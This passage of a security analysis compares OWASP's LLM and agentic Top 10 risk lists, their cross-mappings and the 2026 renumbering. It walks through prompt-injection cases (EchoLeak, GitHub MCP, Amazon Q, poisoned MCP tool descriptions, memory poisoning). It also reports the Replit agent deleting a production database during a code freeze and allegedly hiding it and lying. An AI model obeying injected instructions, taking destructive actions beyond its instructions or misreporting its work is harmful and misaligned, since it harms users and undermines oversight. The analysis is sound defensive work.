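PointGuard AI instead calls ASI03 "the agentic evolution" of LLM06. That is right about permissions, but ASI02 is the natural successor for functions. Galileo reports that ASI02 builds on OWASP's remedies for LLM06 and extends them to multi-step plans and to work that agents delegate to each other. Adversa AI covers the most of LLM06 with a single category, ASI02. It lists four ways tool access goes wrong: too many tools, too much permission, too little oversight and too much autonomy. This list is almost the same as LLM06's, with autonomy split into two parts. It works as a checklist for configuring tools but not for inherited credentials, because Adversa AI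 excludes privilege escalation from ASI02.

OWASP lists more links than any of these because it included categories that Excessive Agency (LLM06) aggravates. An attacker who hijacks an agent's goal can do more harm if the agent has broad access. A forged message between agents (ASI07) is more dangerous if the recipient can make payments, and a fault spreads further (ASI08) if no agent has to stop for approval. Too much power doesn't cause the original failure in any of these cases. ASI02 and ASI03 are therefore the best candidates for LLM06's successors, while OWASP's six links are the better guide to where a team should look for its effects.

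### Prompt injection as a technique, goal hijack as a result

Prompt injection (LLM01) is an attack technique, and goal hijack (ASI01) is one of its possible results. OWASP cites LLM01 for six categories because prompt injection can also give an attacker access to an agent's credentials, make the agent run code, poison its memory, start a failure that spreads, or mislead the person who relies on it. Only ASI01 is mainly about how injected instructions change the agent's goals.

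The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot fits both LLM01 and ASI01. Bhavsar and colleagues explain that the attacker sent one email containing hidden instructions. The recipient never opened it, but Copilot found it during a routine search and followed the instructions. The attack fits LLM01 because the model followed text that it should have treated as data. It fits ASI01 because the assistant pursued the attacker's goal instead of answering its user's question, and leaked internal data. NeuralTrust adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

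Adversa AI distinguishes the two risks by scope, duration and target, and limits prompt injection to attacks that affect a single response. Duration is an unreliable test, because OWASP's example of ASI01, EchoLeak, could take place entirely within one answer to one question. A more useful test is whether the agent began to pursue a different objective.

By that test, ASI01 leaves out some prompt injection. If a user tricks a shop's chatbot into writing an insulting poem, the text embarrasses the company, but the chatbot has no plan or task to divert, so the attack clearly belongs under LLM01 instead. ASI01 also covers some attacks that need no injected prompt. Adversa AI includes tampering with an agent's configuration under ASI01, so an attacker who edits the file that defines the agent's task hijacks its goal without sending it a message.

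For ASI01, according to NeuralTrust, OWASP recommends requiring human approval for actions that change the goal and considering "intent capsules", which attach the goal and its limits to each cycle of the agent's work. A chatbot that answers one question at a time does not need these defences, but treating all natural-language input as untrusted helps protect both chatbots and agents.

Two risks can be related even if OWASP's appendix doesn't link them. For example, OWASP doesn't cite LLM01 (prompt injection) for ASI02 (tool misuse), although it includes prompt injection among the causes of tool misuse, and Galileo describes prompt injection as a frequent trigger.

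### Unchecked output, poisoned data and misinformation

Improper Output Handling (LLM05) has a clear successor in ASI05, since both concern model output that becomes an instruction to a computer. A vulnerability in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, involved both entries. The program used a sandbox, the standard defence for ASI05, to confine the agent to one folder. But it made the mistake that LLM05 describes by accepting a folder name from the model as the sandbox boundary without checking it. The model could then write files and run commands outside the intended folder just by supplying a different folder name. According to NeuralTrust, the flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 and had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

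LLM05 remains broader in that it covers problems that don't require an agent. For example, if a website displays a chatbot's answer without removing the code in it, a script in the answer may run in a visitor's browser. The website's developer can fix this with ordinary web security.

OWASP also cites LLM05 for ASI09, which is about deceived people. It probably does so because a person can also act on model output without checking it. If so, the link stretches LLM05 well beyond its definition, which concerns output that goes to other software.

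Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) both lead to ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning). ASI06 covers the part they share, planted content in a store that the model searches, and adds the agent's own memory. The two entries lose different parts in the merger:

- **Training data.** LLM04 also covers someone who manipulates the data used to train or fine-tune a model. ASI04 applies if a company obtains the poisoned model from a supplier, but no agentic category is about a company's own training data.
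- **Data extraction.** LLM08 also covers attackers who get information out of a vector database, for instance by reconstructing the original text from its embeddings. ASI06 is about false information going in.

McClellan observes that many companies use the same controls for reading from a memory store as for writing to it, so any process with access can plant instructions. Restricting write access addresses ASI06 but doesn't stop an employee from retrieving a document she has no right to see, which LLM08 still covers.

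The closest successor to Misinformation (LLM09) is ASI09, because both are about people who believe what a model tells them. In Galileo's medical example, an attacker with access to a hospital's internal wiki adds a hidden instruction to double the recommended dose of all opioids. An agent includes the inflated doses in its summary, and the physician doesn't check them against the original guideline. Galileo classifies the case between ASI02 and ASI06, based on how the attack works. But the harm also depends on the physician trusting the summary, and ASI09 covers that kind of trust.

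If there was no attacker and the model got the dose wrong, the danger to the patient is the same and LLM09 clearly applies. ASI09 fits less well because its definition refers to adversaries or misaligned designs, and an occasional error involves neither. The LLM Top 10 is the main guidance for application teams that want to reduce ordinary hallucinations.

ASI08 (Cascading Failures) also descends from LLM09, through T5 in the threats guide. This is a sound inference rather than an official link, because OWASP cites Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, and Excessive Agency for ASI08, but not LLM09.

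### The supply chain returns

LLM03 and ASI04 are the only pair in the appendix linked solely to each other. OWASP linked them this way only after reversing an earlier decision.

In the first edition of the threats guide, OWASP left supply chain risk to LLM03. In December 2025 it added a supply chain category to the agentic Top 10 and a new threat, T17 (Supply Chain Compromise), to version 1.1 of the guide. OWASP defines T17 as the inclusion of vulnerable, malicious or outdated components in an agent, through which an attacker can manipulate the agent's actions, obtain data or run code.

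Version 1.1 still contains the statement about the supply chain that "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability." This is almost certainly left over from the first edition, and it no longer represents OWASP's position.

OWASP uses nearly the same fact to justify opposite decisions in the old passage and the new section on T17. It first wrote that agents "exacerbate" the risk but that LLM03 was sufficient, and later that they "significantly" amplify it and so a separate threat was needed. OWASP argues that agents are long-lived, call tools by themselves and work with other agents, so one compromised component can lead to misuse across all of them. All of this was already true in February 2025, so the decision probably changed because there was more evidence by December. Both scenarios under T17 are incidents from July 2025, involving Amazon Q and Replit. MCP, through which an agent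 can connect to tools written by strangers, had also become common enough for OWASP to add a threat about protocols.

Some supply-chain attacks on agents don't need a separate category. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a publishing token stolen through a compromised scanner to release two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The library has about 95 million downloads a month. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, quarantined the two versions about 45 minutes after the first release, according to NeuralTrust. NeuralTrust uses the incident to illustrate ASI04, but LLM03 covers it equally well because the malicious code could have harmed any program that installed the library, whether or not it was an agent.

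McClellan's example is more specific to agents. Someone publishes an MCP server for human-resources tools with a name similar to a legitimate server's, and an engineer installs it. The agent reads the tools' descriptions to decide when to use them, and those descriptions contain hidden instructions to send out personnel data. The server may contain no malicious code. A scanner for known vulnerabilities would find nothing, because the attack is in text that only a language model would obey.

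A developer typically chooses a library before release, while an agent may load tools, prompts or other agents as it runs. A tool description that was harmless when approved can change later. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP therefore recommends rechecking each component at runtime against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. It also recommends a kill switch to revoke a compromised component everywhere.

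The published examples do not all fit this definition. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an attack through GitHub's MCP server as the example of ASI04 and the Amazon Q incident as the example of ASI02. NeuralTrust classifies them the other way round, which fits the definitions better. In the GitHub attack, which the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, an agent with access to public and private repositories read a malicious issue (a public problem report) and then published details of the private repositories. Nobody had compromised the server, which delivered the issue as it was supposed to. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker had altered the product before Amazon shipped it.

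The guide's Replit scenario is the weakest fit for T17. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production environments, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts. These are failures in how the company set up its agent, not in a component that someone had tampered with, so the scenario doesn't meet OWASP's definition.

### Entries without a successor

Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) has no successor. The threats guide had no links to it, but the appendix links it to ASI03, ASI07 and ASI10, in which data can escape through misused credentials, intercepted messages and rogue agents respectively. The appendix doesn't link it to ASI02, even though the bank example and the GitHub attack both end with confidential data disclosed through a legitimate tool. The links therefore don't cover every way an agent may leak data.

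Some agentic categories mention the loss of information. Galileo's description of ASI02 includes data exfiltration as one possible result of tool misuse, and in ASI09 an attacker extracts information from people who trust an agent. LLM02 is about the disclosure itself, whatever caused it. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant about pay in her department, and it answers with her colleagues' salaries because the files were in its document store. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and it hasn't exceeded its permissions. LLM02 covers this problem directly, whereas tool misuse would have to be stretched to fit it. LLM02 also points to the right remedy, which is to control what data the assistant can retrieve for each user.

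System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) has no link in either the appendix or the threats guide. One explanation is that the leak does little harm by itself and the agentic Top 10 covers what follows. An attacker who uses a password found in the system prompt falls under ASI03, and one who studies the prompt to write more convincing instructions falls under ASI01. For ASI01, OWASP recommends locking system prompts and keeping a record of versions, which prevents changes to the prompt but doesn't keep it secret.

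LLM07 is still useful to a team that builds agents, because an agent's system prompt may describe its tools, its spending limits and when it asks for approval. The best protection is to enforce those limits in ordinary software, so that an attacker gains little from reading them. A team that works only through the ten agentic categories may miss this advice, which comes from LLM07.

Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) has no direct link, but connects to ASI02 through Resource Overload (T4). OWASP recommends spending limits for ASI02 and rate limits and quotas for ASI08, which McClellan overlooks when he argues that none of the ten categories addresses cost. Those limits don't cover his other point, that companies should watch costs for security reasons as well as financial ones because an unexpected bill may be the first sign of a compromised agent.

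### Why a team may need both lists

A10 Networks suggests that the LLM Top 10 may be enough for a chatbot that writes summaries, because the list mostly deals with separate interactions, while agents work for hours or days, retry tasks and build up memories. Whether the LLM Top 10 is enough therefore depends on whether an application has tools, a lasting memory or contact with other agents, not on whether it is marketed as an agent.

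An application that passes this threshold still faces the older risks. For example, a retailer's support agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds, and its system prompt contains the largest refund it may give without a manager's approval. A customer gets the agent to reveal its instructions, then asks for exactly that amount. The agent has kept its goal and stayed within its permissions, so a review based on the agentic Top 10 might find no fault. Under LLM07, the team would have asked why the limit was in the prompt and whether a separate program should judge each claim. Another customer might have a script send thousands of long questions that never require a tool. The limits on model use under LLM10 would stop the script, but the limits on tool calls under ASI02 wouldn't.

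The same application also needs the agentic Top 10. If the agent remembers earlier conversations, a customer could plant a false refund policy that affects later ones (ASI06). If it takes instructions from a warehouse agent, the team must consider forged messages about returned goods (ASI07). If a second agent automatically orders replacements for refunded items, one mistaken refund can lead to unnecessary purchases (ASI08). A team that used only the LLM Top 10 could find parts of these problems under Data and Model Poisoning or Excessive Agency, but no entry would prompt it to check how the agents verify each other's messages or how far an error can spread between them.

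## What principle sorts the ten agentic categories

An auditor choosing between ASI02 and ASI03 needs to know what separates the categories. Three principles could explain the division: the part of the system under attack, the stage of the attack, and the incidents on record. The table applies each to all ten categories. For the stage of the attack, it labels a category "entry" if it describes how the attacker gains influence over the agent, "means" if it describes what the attacker uses to do harm, and "effect" if it describes the resulting damage. The parts and stages are inferred from OWASP's definitions, and the incidents are those that Sotiropoulos and colleagues name in their launch post.

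| Category | Part under attack | Stage | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Goal | Entry | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Tools | Means | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Identity and permissions | Means | None, only "leaked credentials" |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Third-party components | Entry | GitHub MCP exploit |
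| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code that the agent runs | Means | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Memory and retrieved text | Entry | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages | Entry or means | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | No particular part | Effect | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The person, not the agent | Means or effect | None |
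| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The whole agent | Effect, or the attacker's own agent | Replit |

### The part of the system under attack

This principle works fairly well for ASI01 to ASI07. Each of these categories names something a defender can inspect, such as a tool or a memory store. Sorting them this way continues the method of the threats guide, which started from a diagram of an agent's parts.

An agent's parts are not always separate in practice. According to OWASP's guide, most developers build planning, memory and tool use into the agent's software rather than run them as independent services. The agent's goal, a retrieved document and a tool's reply all reach the model as text, so an attacker who changes one can influence the others. ASI05 is also hard to separate from ASI02 when an agent runs code through a tool.

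ASI08 doesn't fit at all, because OWASP defines it by how a fault spreads, not where it starts. According to SC Media, defenders recognise it by symptoms such as rapid spread and damage that crosses from one customer's environment to another. ASI10 doesn't fit either, because a rogue agent is the source of the harm, and an attacker may have compromised it through its memory, components or messages.

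ASI09 fits more easily if the "system" includes its users. The attacker then targets a person's judgement, much as an attacker targets an agent's goal in ASI01. PointGuard AI pairs these two because both concern what someone steers an agent or a user to do. It arranges all ten categories in five pairs, but the pairs don't share one principle. ASI02 and ASI05 both involve tools and code, while ASI03 and ASI06 have little in common except that agents store both credentials and memories.

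### The stage of an attack

The security company Lakera argues that the categories "are not independent" and describe a progression in four phases. The attacker first changes what the agent treats as true (ASI01 and ASI06). The agent then acts on this using its tools and credentials (ASI02 and ASI03). Next, the compromise spreads through messages and shared components (ASI07 and ASI04), and finally the operator loses control (ASI08). In one example, a finance agent uses valid credentials and an approved payment service to prepare a transfer to an account that its poisoned memory lists as validated. A team that looked only at the payment would miss the poisoning.

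Lakera's phases describe many attacks well, but they don't sort the list. Lakera gives ASI05, ASI09 and ASI10 no clear phase. It puts the supply chain in the spreading phase, although a tampered component is often how an attack begins. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers released malicious code without having to manipulate any model.

The order also varies between accounts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain from goal hijack through tool misuse and cascading failures to human over-trust. But in Sotiropoulos's example of the fraudulent supplier payment, the over-trust comes before the harm, since the operator has to approve the payment. Over-trust (ASI09) can therefore be a step in an attack or its final result.

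A more basic problem is that some failures have no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them nobody supplied a malicious trigger, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. The causes included destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. OWASP's categories cover such cases, especially ASI02, ASI08 and ASI10, but a sequence that starts with an attacker's entry does not.

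The registry can't show how common accidents are, because it contains only events that became public. The people who compiled it work for a company that sells agent-security products. Still, it shows that accidents are more than a theoretical exception.

### Recorded incidents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries in response to real incidents. They say the risks are not theoretical and call them "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but they name a case for only six of the ten categories.

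Of the six cases, only the Replit deletion clearly caused a loss in these accounts. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. Invariant Labs demonstrated the GitHub attack. Sotiropoulos credits the security firm Positive Security with the AutoGPT case, in which a web page gets the agent to run a script that breaks out of the container meant to isolate it. His description of the Gemini case mentions no victim. The Amazon Q attack was real, but the planted instruction failed.

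Demonstrations are useful evidence that an attack is possible, and a security list should not wait for victims, but they don't show what adopters have experienced. The registry has the same imbalance, with 285 records that come from research demonstrations or from researchers who reported a flaw to the vendor, only five of which involved harm.

For ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, Sotiropoulos gives invented scenarios, such as the fake peer agent and the false security alert. He describes the list's goals more modestly than the launch post does, as a periodic refresh based on real incidents and exploits and "integrated with expert views". These three categories probably come from expert judgement.

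There is a reasonable argument for giving expert opinion more weight when a threat is too new to have left a record. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead OWASP's LLM list, make it in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares expert votes with public incidents for 20 candidate risks. Experts ranked the poisoning of persistent memory fourth, but it ranked sixteenth by incidents. The exploitation of MCP tools ranked seventh among experts and sixteenth by incidents. The incident ranks are uncertain, with plausible values from sixth to twentieth for both risks, so the data neither confirm nor refute the experts' concern.

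Even a complete record of incidents would explain only why a risk belongs on the list, not where one category ends and the next begins. EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both leaked data, but OWASP put EchoLeak under ASI01 and the GitHub attack under ASI04 instead of creating a category for data theft.

### Two incidents under two classifications

The Amazon Q and Replit incidents show how much classification depends on who does it. The launch post puts Amazon Q under ASI02 and Replit under ASI10, while the threats guide treats both as supply-chain attacks.

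According to the guide, an attacker placed a prompt in the GitHub repository of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent for VS Code. The prompt told the agent to "wipe the system to a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the altered product as version 1.84.0, which affected thousands of developers before someone caught it. The prompt did not work as the attacker intended.

These facts support the guide's classification, which corresponds to ASI04, because the tampering happened whether or not the prompt worked. ASI02 requires an agent to use a tool unsafely, and the guide reports no such use. The launch post's classification describes the damage the attacker wanted. ASI01 has the same problem, because the attacker tried to give the agent a new goal but apparently failed.

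Published accounts differ on why Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Kumar and colleagues report that it did so during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent was working on a task the user had given it and issued several commands without approval for each one. According to the guide, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. According to Sotiropoulos, it hallucinated a maintenance task and ran the command that deleted the data. He quotes the head of Replit as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it".

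The supply-chain classification is the weakest because none of these accounts mentions a tampered component. If the purchased agent itself counted as the faulty component, every failure of a purchased agent would be a supply-chain incident, and the category would lose its meaning.

ASI02 fits the deletion best, because the agent used a legitimate command destructively and the accounts don't suggest that it had to bypass any access control. ASI10 fits the agent's disregard for the freeze and its false reports if the category includes agents that nobody has compromised, but its formal definition leaves that unclear.

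The case for ASI10 also depends on why the agent's reports were false. If the agent hid its mistake to appear successful, it was deceptive in the sense that matters for a rogue agent. If it hallucinated the test results, as it had hallucinated the fake database or the task, the whole episode was a series of errors. Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks on a later slide, where he points to OpenAI's work on hallucinations. The published accounts don't show which happened, so ASI02 is the safer main label and ASI10 a reasonable second one.

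### What this means for counting incidents

The supply chain category includes neither of these two incidents under the launch post's classification, both under the guide's, and one under the definitions.

Such disagreements have two causes. The first is that an incident may pass through several categories in turn, even if the categories themselves are distinct. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), for example, analysed 185 papers and 547 problem reports from GitHub to classify the failures of coding agents. Its types of failure were meant to be mutually exclusive, but each report could have several labels because many incidents involved more than one type.

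The other cause is that two categories may cover the same event. OWASP's definition of ASI01 lists forged messages as one way to change an agent's objectives, and ASI07 also covers forged messages. A forged message that redirects an agent therefore meets both definitions at once, so a timeline of the attack cannot separate the two categories.

Kumar and colleagues wrote a rule for each agentic category that states the minimum evidence it requires, then applied the rules to the 451 records within the list's scope. Every record received at least one category, and 350 received more than one, for a total of 964 labels, or an average of 2.14 per record. Counting each label as a separate incident would therefore more than double the number of incidents.

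The registry's labels are useful for finding similar cases, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the counts don't measure how common or serious each risk is. The categories overlap, and 175 of the 451 records got their labels only from the rules. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same category.

Two other studies give an idea of what such a test might find, although neither used OWASP's ten agentic categories. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, two coders chose the same main class of attack in 78.6% of the records they could compare. Lambros and Wilson used the candidate entries for the LLM Top 10 to classify 46 incidents that OWASP's agentic group had collected, and only 26% of the labels matched. Some of the difference may come from their use of language models to classify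 the incidents. They also found that some categories overlap so much that neither people nor models can reliably tell them apart.

The *Agents of Chaos* coders disagreed even more about what to count. One identified 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 appeared on both lists. Some of the remaining differences arose because one coder split an attack that the other counted as one. Totals by category would therefore be uncertain even if the coders agreed on every label.

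OWASP faces the same problem in its own reports. Its quarterly round-ups of exploits link each incident to both the LLM and the agentic lists, according to the OWASP summary for the third quarter of 2026. The first-quarter round-up includes an attack on Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP's labels for the attack include ASI02, according to Claw Times. Kumar and colleagues' rule for ASI10, the rogue agents category, includes agents that an adversary operates, so an attack of this kind would also fall under ASI10 in their registry.

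A team can still produce useful statistics if it records every category that the evidence supports, marks one as the main category and writes down the rule for choosing it. It should also report incident and label counts separately. The team can then compare one quarter with the next, as long as the rule has stayed the same.

### Criticism and defence of the list

Cisco published the most direct criticism in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), released the same month as the list. Cisco credits OWASP with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories. But it objects that both OWASP lists are deliberately narrow, cover little of an AI system's lifecycle, lack detail on how attacks appear in practice and are hard to translate into security controls. Cisco was presenting a broader framework of its own, although a Cisco researcher, Hyrum Anderson,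 sat on the board that reviewed the agentic list.

The objection about narrowness is correct, but any list of ten has this limit. The objection about detail applies mainly to the identifiers. The text behind them is more specific. For example, Bhavsar and colleagues found seven variants of goal hijacking in OWASP's documents, and a report that gives only "ASI01" omits that information. The complaint about controls is the least convincing, since OWASP recommends concrete measures such as call limits, expiring credentials and signed messages.

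*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic initiative ranked first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, ahead of two frameworks at 62.2%. But it gave direct and specific guidance on only 14.5%, or about 28 threats. The score covers the initiative's work rather than the Top 10 alone, so the list by itself may score lower.

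That study mixes principles too, so OWASP is not unusual in doing so. Its nine groups of threats include data leakage (a result), injection (a technique) and non-determinism (a property of language models). The study combined these different kinds of things even without a limit of ten entries, probably because each group is useful to someone defending a system.

This is also the best defence of the agentic Top 10. OWASP aims for an "accessible, operational format", and Sotiropoulos's slides describe the aim as focusing attention on ten risks, with examples and measures that readers can act on. Neither goal requires categories that don't overlap. A team loses a little time if it considers the same forged message under both ASI01 and ASI07, but it may not use a perfectly logical scheme at all if the scheme is unfamiliar.

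The defence is weaker for another goal that Sotiropoulos and colleagues set for the list, providing a "shared language". People can share a language only if they use its words in roughly the same way. OWASP could keep the overlapping categories and still publish a rule for choosing the main one, as Kumar and colleagues did for their registry.

If the list is meant to guide action, the type of defence may explain its divisions better than any of the three principles. ASI08 then fits because isolation and circuit breakers limit the spread of a fault wherever it began, and ASI10 fits because an operator has to detect and contain a misbehaving agent before knowing the cause. Sotiropoulos's summary of defences supports this reading. His preventive measures cover inputs, tools, credentials, memory and components, which are the subjects of ASI01 to ASI06. His detection measures include monitoring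 for drift, checks for forged messages and limits on the spread of damage, which correspond to ASI10, ASI07 and ASI08 respectively.

ASI09 is the exception, because the summary recommends human approval of individual actions but no measure to stop the approver from trusting the agent too much. Some defences, such as logging, also serve many categories, so this principle doesn't produce exclusive classes either.

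It does help a team judge what a security product leaves out. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents guardrails, software that screens an agent's activity for risks, and its list of risks covers six of the ten agentic categories, omitting ASI04, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10. A filter on one agent's inputs and outputs is poorly suited to verifying a component's origin, authenticating messages between other agents or containing a fault that has already spread. A company using such a filter would still need separate defences for the four missing categories.

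## August 2026: the new LLM Top 10 and the mapping after renumbering

The agentic Top 10 cites risks in the LLM Top 10 by number, and most of those numbers refer to different risks in the new edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. All ten risks from 2025 are still on the list, one of them under a new name, but only Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure have kept their places.

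### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP ranked the earlier editions by community vote alone, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents. For the 2026 edition it also used incident data. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) mentions thousands of incidents but doesn't say how it weighted them against the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), citing the Top 10 itself, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and had enough information to classify 6,639 of them, or 86%. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and, Respan adds, a database of harm caused by AI. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that one year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

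OWASP can't have simply averaged the vote and incident ranks. Prompt Injection came first in the vote but fell outside the top ten by number of incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores that reflect how far ahead each risk was, or adjusted the result by judgement.

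OWASP attributes the low count for Prompt Injection to a "defense effect", arguing that security teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it. An injected prompt that leaks customer records may be recorded as a data leak. Invicti goes further and concludes from the low count that the defences are working, but attacks that nobody noticed or reported would also produce a low count. The low rate of matching labels in Lambros and Wilson's test suggests that the classification may be unreliable too.

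Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but a count of incidents doesn't measure their cost. The incident ranking also depends on the choice of databases, because a database of AI harms is more likely than a database of software vulnerabilities to include false answers.

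The vote and the incident data were consistent on Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. Unbounded Consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth, which Mend.io attributes to the vote. Improper Output Handling fell the most, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened its scope.

### What the old numbers now mean

The table follows the new order as Respan and SC Media report it. The last column shows which 2026 entry has the 2025 number.

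| 2025 entry | 2026 number | Risk that now has the old number |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 | Unbounded Consumption |
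| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08, as Hidden Context Exposure | Misinformation |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 | Improper Output Handling |

LLM06 has now referred to three different risks in three editions, because in the 2023 list it was Sensitive Information Disclosure.

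After the renumbering, 14 of the 23 links to LLM entries in the appendix to the agentic Top 10 use a number that now belongs to a different risk, as do 12 of the 14 links in the threats guide. These links are still correct for the 2025 edition, but anyone who copies them without the year creates an error. The title of the agentic list, Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, makes this more likely because a reader might expect its references to match the 2026 LLM list, which OWASP published eight months later.

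Some misreadings are easy to notice. Under the new numbers, ASI04, on the supply chain, would seem to relate to Excessive Agency, and ASI05, on code execution, to Data and Model Poisoning. A misread LLM06 is harder to spot. OWASP links LLM06 to ASI02 (Tool Misuse & Exploitation) and ASI08 (Cascading Failures), among others. A reader could easily believe that both relate to Unbounded Consumption, the new LLM06, because tool loops and spreading faults can run up large bills.

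Even accounts of the new edition can mix up the numbers. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* correctly reports in its text that Improper Output Handling fell to tenth place, but its table lists that risk as LLM06 and puts Unbounded Consumption tenth. Readers can catch such mistakes by checking each risk's name as well as its number.

### Translating one line of a threat model

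Suppose a retailer wrote a threat model for its support agent in spring 2025. One line reads: "Customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the agent uses its refund tool to pay her for goods she never bought. T2, LLM06." The team now wants to add the category from the agentic Top 10 and update the LLM Top 10 number.

| List | Identifier | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic threats guide | T2 Tool Misuse | The team's original label |
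| Agentic Top 10 | ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | OWASP cites T2 for ASI02, according to Galileo |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | OWASP states the link in both the guide and the agentic Top 10 |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The same entry, moved from sixth to third |

The updated label would be "T2; ASI02; LLM06:2025, now LLM03:2026 (Excessive Agency)". Keeping the old number lets an auditor trace the line back to earlier reports.

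The team should still check the definition at each step. ASI02 applies because the agent was allowed to issue refunds. If the hidden instruction had made the agent use a manager's leftover login, ASI03 (Identity & Privilege Abuse) would fit better, even though the team had written T2.

The guide also links T2 to LLM03 and LLM08, which were Supply Chain and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025 and are now LLM04 and LLM09. If the team had copied all three numbers and then changed only LLM06 to LLM03, the line would contain LLM03 twice with two meanings. Replacing the numbers one after another in a document can also cause errors. Changing every LLM06 to LLM03 and then every LLM03 to LLM04 turns Excessive Agency into Supply Chain. The team can avoid this by adding ":2025" to every old number before translating any of them.

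T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability) has no corresponding entry in the agentic Top 10 or in either edition of the LLM Top 10. A finding under LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, may have no exact 2025 equivalent because the older entry covered only the system prompt.

### Whether the two lists have moved closer

OWASP has drawn a clearer boundary between its lists. As Respan and Invicti explain, the LLM Top 10 covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic Top 10 covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. OWASP advises readers to consult both, since many incidents fall on the boundary. Two of the LLM entries, Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, refer readers to the agentic list, and an appendix maps all ten LLM risks to the agentic Top 10 and eight other frameworks.

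The boundary between the two lists separates applications better than it separates risks. Excessive Agency stays in the LLM Top 10 and rose to third place largely because agents cause so much of the damage. Mend.io suggests sorting AI components by whether they can call tools, whether they keep information between sessions, and what they can write to. These criteria are useful for an inventory, but Mend.io also expects them to show which list governs a component. An agent needs both lists, because its model is a component as well as an actor.

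OWASP has also added more about agents to the LLM entries. The table summarises changes that Respan and Invicti describe. The last column is an inference from the definitions, not OWASP's own mapping.

| 2026 entry | What it includes about agents | Closest agentic category |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Instructions that arrive through a tool's output or persist in memory | ASI01, ASI06 |
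| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks through tool calls, reasoning traces and logs | None |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Costs that multiply through chains of MCP tools | ASI02, ASI08 |
| LLM07 Misinformation | False output that triggers an action or misleads another agent | ASI08 |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Disclosure of tool descriptions and the rules of a workflow | None |
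| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Insecure code written by coding assistants | ASI05 |

The change to Misinformation closes one of the larger gaps. The entry now covers false output that influences an automated workflow or an agent's action, as T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks) already did in the threats guide. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files a critical report, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. LLM07:2026 covers this case fully, and ASI08 would apply only if the error spread further.

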